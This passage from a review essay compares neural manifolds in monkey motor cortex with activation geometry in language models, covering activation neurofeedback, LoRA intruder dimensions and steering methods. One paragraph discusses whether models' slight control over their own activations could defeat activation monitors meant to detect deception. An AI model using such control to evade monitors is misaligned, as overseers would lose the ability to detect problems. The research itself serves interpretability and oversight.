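Aoki and colleagues tested four models at five depths with three sets of sentences. They measured both the activations and the model's rating of each sentence, for a total of 120 comparisons. Of these, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction.

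| Comparisons | Significant |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | 24 of 40 |
| Moral acceptability | 13 of 40 |
| Truth | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 30 |
| Two Llama 3.1 models together | 20 of 60 |

The standardised effects were all below 0.5. Forty-five is far more than chance would produce, so there was probably an effect, but it was small and depended heavily on the model and the material.

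This experiment is closer to the monkey task than the explicit control task is. The monkeys also had to discover an unexplained rule from the results of their own activity over many trials. Their hands barely moved, so they could not produce the required activity by moving differently. Fixing the sentence similarly keeps a model from producing the required activations by changing the text. In the explicit control task, the model made a single attempt, and the sentence it wrote became new input that could produce the activations by itself.

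Aoki and colleagues tested only directions with a clear meaning, so they did not compare familiar directions with unfamiliar ones, which was the central comparison in the 2014 experiment. Their weak result suggests that models have trouble with this kind of learning in general, but it is little evidence of whether models learn more easily along directions they already use. Li and colleagues did compare directions, but the choice of words in their task could explain much of the difference.

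### Separating the writer from the reader

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* by having one model write sentences and scoring the activations of another. If a model uses access to its own activations, it should do better when its own activations are scored than its general skill as a writer would predict.

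They paired five models in every combination and used 42 different scores. Most of these were hard to guess from the text, and some came from directions ranked as low as principal component 3,000. They scaled each score so that 100 points covered nearly the whole range for ordinary sentences. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points in the requested direction and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. The shifts for the other three models were within one point of zero.

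However, Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' scores by similar amounts, and neither did significantly better with its own activations than the researchers' statistical model predicted. So a good writer can learn from the scores alone which sentences raise them, even when it is unclear how the scores relate to the text. This supports Aoki and colleagues' explanation of explicit control, although Li and colleagues used different models.

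In a second experiment, Baldelli and colleagues inserted the same sentence as the model's reply on each of 30 turns. They compared real with random scores under instructions to maximise and to minimise:

control = (real − random when maximising) − (real − random when minimising)

Suppose the model is told to maximise the score, and on the last turn the score averages 56 with real feedback and 53 with random feedback; when the model is told to minimise it, the averages are 52 and 51. Control is then (56 − 53) − (52 − 51) = 2 points. Any drift that is the same under both instructions cancels out.

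Three of the ten models showed some control. It reached 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero. In the two Qwen models, most of the effect appeared about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and very little a third of the way through.

A few models can therefore adjust their activations slightly without changing their words or weights. These averages pool all 42 scores, so they do not show whether control weakens as variance falls. The effects look too small and irregular to defeat activation monitors, which check a model's internal state for signs of problems such as deception. That could change with more capable models.

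### Control without much variance

Models do better when the instructions name what they should represent. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. The word "orange" was then the strongest reading from its activations across a range of layers. Over many such trials, the target concept almost never appeared without an instruction. It appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it, and most often when the model was told to think about it.

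The researchers read these concepts from what they call the J-space. They gave each token in the model's vocabulary a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The J-space contains every point formed by combining a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

This is evidence against using variance alone to predict what a model can control. It fits the simulations by Gurnani and colleagues, in which controllability mattered more than geometry. But the J-space differs from a low-ranking principal component because its directions may together span the whole activation space. It is small in the sense that only a few of them are strongly active at once, which makes it closer to the sparse picture of motor cortex activity than to a flat subspace. The model also didn't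 have to discover anything from a score, so the experiment tests control more than learning.

### New directions in the weights

The monkeys that learned outside-manifold decoders needed days, perhaps because their neural connections had to change. The nearest equivalent for a language model is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a particular task. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) examined in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* whether fine-tuning strengthens the directions already in a model's weights or adds new ones.

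A layer uses weight matrices to turn one list of numbers into another. Singular value decomposition writes such a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part maps one input direction, v, to one output direction, u. The singular value σ is how much the part scales its input, so the parts with the largest values have the most effect on what the matrix does.

Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W. A cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

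W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α scales the update. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 8 adjusts 65,536.

Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for singular vectors in the fine-tuned matrix that were unlike any in the original. They measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a vector an intruder dimension if its similarity to every original vector fell below a threshold.

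Suppose a matrix stretches four perpendicular directions by 5, 4, 3 and 2, and an update then stretches an equal mixture of all four.

| Strength of the update | Closest similarity between the new top direction and any original one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.54 |

With a threshold of 0.6, only the strongest update creates an intruder. The intruder is a new mixture of the original singular vectors, just as an outside-manifold pattern is a new combination of the same units. But unlike the monkeys' manifold, the original singular vectors here span the whole space, so the intruder does not lie outside their span.

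The researchers studied LLaMA2-7B after fine-tuning on code or mathematics, and RoBERTa-base, a smaller model, after fine-tuning on six classification tasks. Full fine-tuning almost never produced intruders among the ten strongest directions of each matrix. LoRA produced them in LLaMA2-7B at r up to at least 256, and consistently in RoBERTa at r up to 16. With r = 2,048, LLaMA2-7B had none after training on mathematics, and its weights looked much like those from full fine-tuning. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) describes the finding as widely replicated and examines how strong an update must be to produce an intruder.

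Since both methods reached the same accuracy on the RoBERTa tasks, the new directions seem to come from the training method and not from what the tasks required. The settings also mattered. When Shuttleworth and colleagues held α at 8 instead of setting it to twice r, even very large values of r produced intruders, with no gain in accuracy. In the monkey experiments, by contrast, the experimenters chose decoders that the animals could not use well without new patterns.

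### What the new directions cost

Models with more intruders also tended to show more forgetting. In RoBERTa, the researchers measured forgetting as worse prediction of the kind of text the model was originally trained on, and its rank correlation with the number of intruders across training runs was 0.97. In LLaMA2-7B, they measured forgetting as lower scores on unrelated tasks, and the rank correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task in either model.

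The researchers tested whether the intruders caused the forgetting by weakening only the strongest one in each matrix. In a version of LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics, cutting these intruders to 30% of their strength reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that the intruders contributed to the forgetting and that the model didn't need them at full strength for the new task.

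Learning along existing directions does not guarantee that a model keeps its old abilities. After training on a single task, the fully fine-tuned models usually forgot more than the LoRA models did, despite having almost no intruders. But when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, the LoRA model gained intruders with each task, and its performance on earlier tasks fell faster than the fully fine-tuned model's.

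### From weights back to activations

Directions in a weight matrix are not the same as directions in which activations vary. *Why Steering Works* (2026) offers a way to connect them, by treating a weight update as something that adds a change to the activations as text passes through the model. If the update is ΔW and the incoming activations are h, the immediate change in a layer's output is

Δh = ΔW h

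LoRA changes a layer's output by (α/r)BAh, so the changes span at most r dimensions, however varied the text. The activations may or may not have already used those dimensions. An intruder dimension resembles no single direction in the old matrix, but it could still push activations along a combination of directions they often occupied, because activations also depend on the input and the other layers. Full fine-tuning could leave the strongest directions in each matrix almost unchanged and still produce an unfamiliar activation through many small changes that add up.

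We therefore can't tell from the number of intruders whether a model has learned within its usual activation space. An experiment closer to the monkey studies would record a model's activations on the same text before and after fine-tuning, then split the difference into a part inside the original subspace and a part outside it, as Oby and colleagues did with the monkeys' new patterns. Passing each part separately through the rest of the model would show which part improved performance on the new task.

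## Steering language models along and off their usual activations

Models have little success at changing their own activations when the text is fixed, but researchers can change them directly by steering, which alters the activations at one layer while the model runs. Later layers then work from the altered activations. Several studies from 2026 found that steered models give more orderly or fluent output when the altered activations stay close to ordinary ones. There is much weaker evidence for the broader claim that a model is easier to steer along the directions it already uses, because directions in which activations vary a lot may influence the output much less than unusual ones.

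### Adding a vector

The standard method adds the same vector to the activations of every token:

steered h = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations for one token, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. To find v, researchers usually run the model on pairs of texts that differ in the quality they want to control, such as polite and rude replies, and subtract the rude average activation from the polite one. If polite replies average (4, 1) and rude ones (2, 2), the vector is (2, −1), and a strength of 1 moves an activation from (3, 2) to (5, 1). Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, needed only 20 pairs of texts for each quality.

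Stronger steering tends to damage the text. *Why Steering Works* distinguishes preference, the model's leaning towards the target quality, from utility, its ability to write something coherent that does the task, whatever the tone. Asked for a positive restaurant review, a steered model might produce "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##", which has the right sentiment but is useless. In tests on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference at first rose in proportion to steering strength and then levelled off. Utility was highest with almost no steering and fell as the strength grew in either direction.

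The paper explains both curves with a quantity called validity, D, which falls as steering pushes activations away from the manifold:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

preference = (aα + b)D(α) + c

utility = kD(α) + d

The steered activation is closest to the manifold at strength α₀, and L and p set how quickly validity falls. Preference and utility are log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a probability to one minus that probability. Suppose α₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 0.5, a = 1 and k = 3, and the other constants are zero.

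| Strength | Validity | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 2.68 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.79 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 1.94 | 0.73 |

Doubling the strength from 4 to 8 adds only 0.15 to preference and costs 0.61 in utility.

These equations fitted the measurements closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. The fit is less impressive given that the preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, enough to fit many smooth curves, because α₀, L and p take separate values for positive and negative strengths. The paper also assumes that a manifold exists and does not measure how far the steered activations were from it, so the fit doesn't establish that leaving the manifold causes the damage.

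### A curve through the days of the week

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fit a manifold using tasks simple enough that they knew the order its points should follow. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, for example, which day comes four days after Monday, and asked similar questions about months, letters and ages. For each question they recorded the activations at layer 28, just before the answer, and the probability the model gave to every possible answer.

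They used PCA to reduce the activations to 64 dimensions. Then they averaged the activations that shared a correct answer, which gave seven points for the days of the week, and drew a smooth curve through the points in order. The curve was a nearly circular loop. The researchers fitted a second curve to the outputs, after taking the square root of each probability so that the ordinary distance between two sets of probabilities would measure how much they differ. This curve was also a loop. When the answer is Wednesday, for example, the model gives most of the remaining probability to the neighbouring days, so its outputs for neighbouring days are similar.

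The next step was to compare distances on the two curves. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle, Tuesday is three times as far from Friday as from Wednesday along the circle, but only about 2.2 times as far in a straight line. If the outputs change by equal steps from day to day, distances along the circle will match the output distances better than straight-line distances will. The table gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve.

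| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Part of this match comes from the method. Both curves pass through the same labelled points in the same order. If the points on each curve are spaced fairly evenly, the distances along the two curves will be highly correlated even if neither curve influences the other. The correlations for letters and ages are therefore weak evidence of a special link between activations and outputs. The low straight-line correlations are more informative because they show that the activations for ages bend a great deal.

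### From Tuesday to Friday

To test for a causal link, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the model's activation from its average for Tuesday to its average for Friday in 50 steps, and recorded the output at each step. They repeated this for other pairs of days and for the other tasks, averaging over 16 questions.

Steering along the curve changed the most likely answer from Tuesday to Wednesday, then to Thursday and Friday. When the steering followed a straight line instead, probability jumped between answers that were not neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated words exceeded that of any single valid answer.

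The straight path does badly because it cuts across the inside of the circle. If the circle's radius is 1, the point halfway between Tuesday and Friday is 0.22 from the centre. It is 0.81 from Wednesday and Thursday, 0.97 from Tuesday and Friday, and 1.22 from Sunday, on the far side. No day is close, so the later layers receive an activation unlike any that an ordinary question produces.

At each step, the researchers measured the distance from the model's output to the nearest point on the output curve as −log Σ√(pq), where p and q are the probabilities at the two points. For weekdays, the total distance was 0.34 when steering along the activation curve and 0.93 when steering in a straight line. For ages, it was 5.21 and 13.49. Across the four tasks, following the activation curve reduced the deviation by a factor of 2.8 on average.

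Some of the extra damage from steering in a straight line could come from erasing information that steering along the curve preserved. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced only the 64 leading components when they steered along the curve, keeping the rest of the activation from the original question, but replaced the whole activation, all 4,096 numbers, when they steered in a straight line.

The curve also benefited from labels. It runs through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday because the researchers grouped the activations by correct answer and made the curve pass through every group's average. For letters and ages they also supplied the order of the points, but for weekdays and months they took it from the points' positions around the loop. Three short straight segments, from Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday to Friday, would probably also have produced the days in order. The experiment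 therefore shows that passing through ordinary activations gives ordinary outputs, but it is weaker evidence about whether the smooth curve between them matters. Anyone who only wants the model to answer "Friday" can use the direct path, since both paths end at Friday's average.

The method extended to two dimensions. In another task, the researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model 2,048 words from a random walk across it. The model learned from this text alone which words were neighbours. Steering along one axis of the fitted surface moved the prediction along a row of the grid, and steering along the other axis moved it along a column. The words' arrangement came only from the prompt, so activations can take on an orderly shape that training did not give those words.

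### When the halfway point is the goal

Intermediate states matter more when the goal is to reach one of them. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. The researchers then tried to steer activations from lists with a mean of 300 halfway towards those for a mean of 700, while keeping the standard deviation at 100.

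Steering in a straight line could bring the predicted mean to 500, but it spread the predictions much too widely. Steering along a fitted curve moved the mean and kept the spread close to its target. A third method used a path built from linear probes, which are classifiers trained to identify the mean from the activations. This method preserved the spread only between means of about 300 and 500.

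The wide predictions were wrong for this purpose, but the model may produce similar ones without steering. Its predictions also widened when the mean of the list itself switched from 300 to 700, and the spread took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Wider predictions are reasonable just after such a switch, when the new mean is still uncertain. An activation can therefore lie off the curve fitted to one task and still resemble activations the model produces in other circumstances. The curves in both studies cover only a few labelled situations, and the full set of ordinary activations must be much larger.

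### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a sequence of outputs along the output curve, such as the probabilities moving day by day from Tuesday to Friday, and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line between the two average activations and adjusted ten control points to bring the model's outputs closer to the target at 20 steps along the path. If ordinary outputs depend on ordinary activations, the line should bend towards the activation curve.

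It did bend that way. The table gives the R² for how closely each path matched the activation curve.

| Task | Path found from the outputs | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This is better evidence than the matching distances, because the search had no direct information about the intermediate points on the activation curve. But the researchers allowed the search to change only 32 of the components in which ordinary activations varied most, so it could not have found a solution outside them. The R² also counted only the directions in which the activation curve extends, so a path could deviate in other directions without lowering its score.

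For months, letters and ages, the researchers penalized activations whose overall size differed from that of ordinary ones, to keep the search out of what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin", a region of unusually large activations. The need for this penalty suggests that unusual activations can also produce the desired outputs. The reverse test shows that a search can lead back to ordinary activations when it starts near them and the setup favors staying there, but not that ordinary outputs require them.

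A test on a small video model has a different weakness. The model predicted the next frame of a game in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Distances along its activation and output curves correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. However, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the "output" from the distances between an activation and points on the activation curve, which builds in much of the agreement. The frames the model drew are more convincing. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along the straight line blurred the car or made its position ambiguous.

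### Repairing a steered activation

Few qualities that people want to control have a known order like the days of the week. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, avoided the need for labels by training a separate network on one billion activations that a language model had produced while reading web pages. This network learned to remove noise from mixtures of the form

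z = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

where z₀ is a real activation, ε is random noise and t is the share of noise. To repair a steered activation, the researchers mixed in noise with t = 0.5 and had the network remove it in 20 steps. The noise hides the finer details of the activation, and the network replaces them with details typical of real ones. Enough of the original push survives for the steering to work.

They tested this on Llama 8B with 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into recognisable features, and with vectors for three personality traits. Another language model scored how strongly each text expressed the target concept and how fluent it was. At equal fluency, text generated from repaired activations expressed the concept more strongly. Since they compared a range of steering strengths, the repair can't have worked only by weakening the steering.

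Even with repair, the outputs were still far from good at high strengths. For one trait, a strength of 3 with repair gave the same fluency as a strength of 2 without it, but both scored only 34 out of 100. Repair also loses a little information, since applying it to unsteered activations made the model slightly worse at predicting text.

This is some of the best evidence that unusual activations cause part of the damage, because the repair network learned only what ordinary activations look like and had no information about fluency. Repair networks trained with more computing power modelled the activations more accurately and, as this explanation predicts, improved steering more.

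### Models that correct themselves

Language models may already do some of this repair. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared real activations with artificial ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. Both sets have the same principal components, but the models' layers treated them differently. Real activations usually grew in overall size from one layer to the next, while the artificial ones often shrank before gradually beginning to grow like real ones.

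At the best layer, the amount of growth separated real from artificial activations almost perfectly, with scores from 0.965 to 0.997 across three models (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A flat subspace therefore leaves out something that affects the model's computation, even when the variance in every direction is correct.

Finlayson and colleagues describe activation space as a cluster of basins, regions in which later layers draw nearby activations together. On this account, steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. It fails if the push is too weak to leave the old basin or so strong that it overshoots the new one. In one example, they pushed only the first token of Llama 3 8B Instruct's reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into a basin associated with refusals. The model then refused to answer, and its later tokens fell into the refusal basin without further steering.

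They tested the idea by steering Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. Their adaptive method chose a separate strength for each token to move its activation to the lowest point of the next basin. The table shows results for 10,000 tokens of general web text, which they tested after tuning the best fixed strength on Wikipedia. The remaining outputs, such as punctuation, were not in any particular language.

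| Strength | Chinese | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference of averages | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Best fixed strength | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Adaptive steering helped, but most of the improvement came from ordinary tuning. On new Wikipedia text, adaptive steering raised the share of Chinese by only one percentage point. All four methods moved activations along the same straight line, which suggests that a straight path can work well if it ends in the right place.

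### Variation and influence

These results concern where an activation ends up. The claim that usual directions steer better concerns something else, the direction of the push. The two come apart easily. Suppose a layer has three activations, an ordinary input x produces (x, 0, x), and the later layers calculate

output = 2 × (second activation) + (third activation)

| Activation to increase by 1 | Does it vary on ordinary inputs? | Change in output |
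|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 0 |
| Second | No | 2 |
| Third | Yes | 1 |

The first activation varies as much as the third but does not affect the output. The second never varies, yet it is the most effective one to steer with. PCA on ordinary inputs would find only the direction (1, 0, 1)/√2, which does not include the second activation.

Azizi and colleagues looked for such differences in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They chose a word that would signal the desired behaviour and calculated how the loss, −log P(word), responds to small changes in the steering vector. They call a direction sharp if the loss curves steeply along it. A small change in a sharp direction can have a large effect that differs from one input to another. They compared the 15 sharpest directions with the 15 in which the activations varied most. The overlap was 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same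 as between two random sets of directions. High variance therefore predicted poorly where the output of these models was most sensitive.

The sharp directions made up only 1% to 5% of a typical steering vector's squared length. If the vector is (0.2, 0.98) and the first axis is sharp, removing the sharp part leaves (0, 0.98), which points in almost the same direction. Removing the sharp part still improved results in all 25 conditions in which the models wrote longer text. At one layer of Mistral-7B, for example, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97. Distance from the manifold alone would not predict this improvement, because the new vector moves activations almost as far as the original. The damage from steering also depends on how later layers respond to each part of the vector.

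Azizi and colleagues make the stronger claim that steering along the sharp part alone reverses the intended behaviour. In 36 conditions, this steering favoured the wrong word on 53% to 100% of inputs. But 53% is close to chance, and steering along random directions favoured the wrong word on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions. Removing the sharp part improved steering, which is better evidence that this part does harm.

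### Routes that are normally idle

The three-activation example also shows how an intervention can mislead researchers about what a model uses. Suppose they want to know where the layer stores x. They run the model with x = 1 and x = 5, which gives the activation patterns (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). They then replace the first pattern's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the second pattern's. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5.

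The model normally uses only the third activation, which still holds the old value of 1, so they haven't found where it stores x. The swap worked because it combined an activation that tracks x without influencing the output with one that influences the output but is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) and found examples in GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

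Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion was too broad, because even sound explanations could meet it. They attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and tested their subspaces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant, Han and colleagues showed that common interventions often produce activations unlike natural ones, and distinguished harmless cases from pernicious ones. In the example, changing (1, 0, 1) to (9, 0, 1) is harmless because the later layers ignore the first activation, but changing it to (1, 2, 1) is pernicious because it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

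Steering through a pathway the model doesn't normally use may be fine for someone who only wants to change the output, provided it has no bad side effects, but anyone trying to explain the model's normal behaviour should avoid it. Wurgaft and colleagues draw conclusions about the model's normal computation from their interventions, so staying close to ordinary activations is a strength of their method, whether or not it makes steering more powerful.

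### Vectors found by training

*Why Steering Works* compares the difference between two average activations with vectors trained to produce the desired text. If directions taken from ordinary activations were the best for steering, the trained vectors should rarely do better. On a set of ten concepts, the researchers combined scores for the concept, the instructions and fluency into one number from 0 to 2.

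| Vector | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Difference of averages | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Trained, three methods | 1.45 to 1.65 | 1.58 to 1.65 |

The trained vectors scored much better, and the score includes fluency, so the gain did not come simply from steering harder at the expense of the text. Their training did not require them to follow directions in which activations usually vary. The paper does not report how unusual their directions were, so the result is not clear evidence that unusual directions steer better, but it does show that taking a vector from ordinary activations does not guarantee the best steering.

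Clearer cases are the large activations that Wurgaft and colleagues had to exclude from their search, and the J-space of Gurnee and colleagues, whose concepts a model can bring up on request even though they account for a small share of the variance. None of these studies isolates the effect of familiarity. Doing so would require comparing directions that influence the output equally and are pushed equally far, but along which activations ordinarily vary by different amounts.

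The evidence for following a curve is also narrow. It comes mainly from Llama models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, and from tasks whose answer is a single day, month, letter or number. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as harder cases they have not tested. A model expresses these behaviours over many sentences, and nobody has a list of labelled points for them, like the days of the week, to draw a curve through.

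## Whether population spaces are causes: comparing the experiments

In most of the experiments on monkeys, people and language models, the subject produces the activity and the experimenters change its effect. In stimulation and steering, the experimenters impose the activity themselves.

| Case | Source of the activity | What the experimenter changes | Time | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New decoder, 2014 | Monkey | Decoder | 400 to 600 trials | Cursor control |
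| Same outside-manifold decoder, in steps | Monkey | Decoder, gradually | 6 to 16 days | Cursor control and activity patterns |
| Reversed path | Monkey | Order of patterns that earns a reward | One to two hours | Order of the patterns |
| Parietal cursor control | Person choosing an aim | Rule linking firing rates to success | About an hour per session | Success and reported aims |
| Feedback with a fixed sentence | Language model | Score | 30 to 50 turns | Activations |
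| Stimulation | Light or electric current | Activity of some neurons | Seconds to minutes | Later activity, sometimes behaviour |
| Steering | Vector added by a researcher | Activations at one layer | One reply or less | Output |

### Four claims

Someone who says that manifolds are real or causal may mean any of four things:

1. The manifold predicts which decoders an animal can learn quickly.
2. Activity outside the manifold is hard for the animal to produce.
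3. The position of the activity on the manifold causes behaviour.
4. Population spaces explain cognition without reference to single neurons.

The 2014 experiment supports the claim that the manifold predicts learning, since that claim requires only a reliable association. The manifold is a rough predictor, though, because monkeys learned some within-manifold decoders poorly, and in simulated networks controllability predicted learning speed better than geometry did.

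Two later results give stronger evidence than a low learning score does that activity outside the manifold is hard to produce. Monkeys needed a week or two of practice before they used new patterns well, and they could not reverse even a familiar path of neural activity within two hours. Neither result shows that the activity is impossible to produce.

None of the learning experiments tests whether position on the manifold causes behaviour, because the animal or person always chose the activity. To test this, an experimenter has to move the activity and see what the animal does.

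The claim about cognition goes furthest beyond the data, since moving a cursor involves little of what people usually call cognition. Sadtler and colleagues speculated, but did not test, that recombining familiar ideas might use patterns inside the manifolds of the relevant brain areas, while inventing a new kind of idea might need patterns outside them.

### Spaces or circuits

The claim about cognition is part of a wider disagreement about what a neural explanation should contain. CCN's *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), a conference session that David Barack and John Krakauer helped organise, contrasts two positions. The Sherringtonian view explains behaviour in terms of individual neurons and the connections between them, as the physiologist Charles Sherrington explained reflexes. The Hopfieldian view, named after John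 Hopfield, explains behaviour in terms of spaces of population activity and movement through them.

Hopfieldians accept that connections matter, but they use connections to explain the space, and the space to explain behaviour. Suppose again that units 1 and 3 always rise and fall together, and that a monkey cannot move a cursor with the readout (1, 0, −1)/√2. A Hopfieldian would explain the failure by saying that the readout lies at right angles to the plane of familiar patterns. The connections explain why there is a plane, but someone who knows only the plane can predict the failure. A Sherringtonian would start the explanation with the connections, such as an input that units 1 and 3 share.

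One argument for the Hopfieldian view is that the space seems to persist even when the particular neurons change. Experimenters who record different samples of neurons from the same population can find similar paths through the space, and in two paralysed people the subspaces for imagined movements stayed recognisable for more than two years. An explanation in terms of particular cells would have to change with each sample.

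Sadtler and colleagues also suggest that low-dimensional patterns may reflect the basic units of voluntary control better than individual neurons do. Their two types of decoder required similar changes in the tuning of individual neural units, so those changes could not explain why the monkeys learned one type better.

A Sherringtonian can accept that result. Tuning describes units one at a time, without the connections between them, so its failure does not count against an explanation that includes connections. The electrodes did not reveal those connections, so the 2014 experiment could not compare that kind of explanation with one based on population spaces.

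### A tool or a discovery

*Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (Humphries, 2020) distinguishes the weak principle, that reducing the dimensions of neural data is a convenient way to make sense of them, from the strong principle, that it reveals the signal the circuit actually uses. In the most extreme form of the strong principle, the tuning of single neurons is a by-product of that signal.

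Counting dimensions cannot settle which principle is right, because the count depends on the analysis. For example, in recordings of about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, 128 components accounted for about 86% of the variance. Humphries argues that 128 could be too high, because the method was linear and the activity may be curved. It could also be too low, because each time step lasted half a second, and longer steps tend to make neurons look more alike.

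The 2014 manifold depended on similar choices, including 45-millisecond bins and ten factors. But those choices alone would not make monkeys learn one type of decoder better than another. The learning results are therefore stronger evidence than any count of dimensions, and Humphries lists them in support of the strong principle. Humphries thinks it would be more compelling to show that natural plasticity is also confined to low-dimensional activity.

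Some features of the brain are hard to explain under the strong principle. A survey of mouse cortex distinguished 117 types of neuron, and the branches of a single neuron can perform their own computations. Simulated networks of simple units produce low-dimensional activity without either feature. Humphries concludes that the brain follows both principles, and that the evidence for the strong one is best in systems that control simple movements or track simple quantities such as head direction. This position is reasonable, and it means that results from the motor cortex may not extend to the rest of cognition.

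### A common cause

A manifold could predict learning perfectly without limiting it, because the circuit's wiring or its inputs could produce both the manifold and the limit on learning. Similarly, a car's top speed predicts which races it will lose, but the engine is responsible for both. By contrast, changing the car's speed at a given moment changes when it arrives.

The manifold is like the top speed because it summarises a range of states, and the activity's position on the manifold is like the current speed. The manifold could therefore be only a summary of what the circuit does, even if position on it is a cause.

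Simulations show how a common cause could produce both the manifold and the limit on learning. Networks with similarly low-dimensional activity differed in how well they learned outside-manifold decoders, and in the re-aiming model, both the manifold and the limit result from the commands an animal uses. These models do not establish that either explanation holds in a monkey, but they show that a low-dimensional manifold does not always imply a fixed limit on learning.

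Either wiring or inputs could also be the common cause. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* (2026) describes a way to tell which. Unstructured stimulation of an area should produce activity on its manifold if the area's own dynamics create the manifold, but should often produce activity elsewhere if structured inputs create it. The same test in the motor cortex would help explain why the monkeys failed.

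Wiring and inputs together determine neural activity, so an experimenter cannot change the manifold without changing at least one of them. It therefore makes little sense to treat the manifold as an additional limit on learning. A better question is how well it captures the features of wiring and inputs that matter for learning. Learning varied widely among within-manifold decoders, which suggests that the manifold captures some of these features and misses others.

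### What the experimenters set

On an interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if setting X, independently of whatever else affects Y, changes Y. In *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) apply a similar standard to neuroscience, treating a relationship as causal only if the experimenter randomised one of its two variables. If an experimenter plays sounds at random and records both neurons and behaviour, the sounds' effects on each are causal, but the link between the neurons and the behaviour is still a correlation.

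By this standard, the 2014 experiment shows that the type of decoder affected learning. The evidence is stronger for monkey L, who received the decoders in a random order, than for monkey J. The experimenters did not set the manifold or the neural activity.

The factors caused the cursor to move because the decoder calculated the cursor's velocity from them. But the experimenters built that link and could have used any other combination of units. For example, with the readout (1, 0, −1)/√2, the cursor moves according to the difference between units 1 and 3, which had never varied before. The cursor's response to a factor is therefore no evidence that the brain uses that factor to move an arm.

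A direct test would change the activity and measure behaviour, but many different changes in activity can lead to the same position on the manifold. For example, the readout (1, 0, 1)/√2 rises by 1 if units 1 and 3 each rise by 0.71, and also if unit 1 alone rises by 1.41. A linear decoder using this readout gives the same output in both cases, but a muscle or another brain area might respond differently. Position on a manifold is a useful kind of cause only if different ways of reaching the same position have similar effects.

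### Pushing the activity directly

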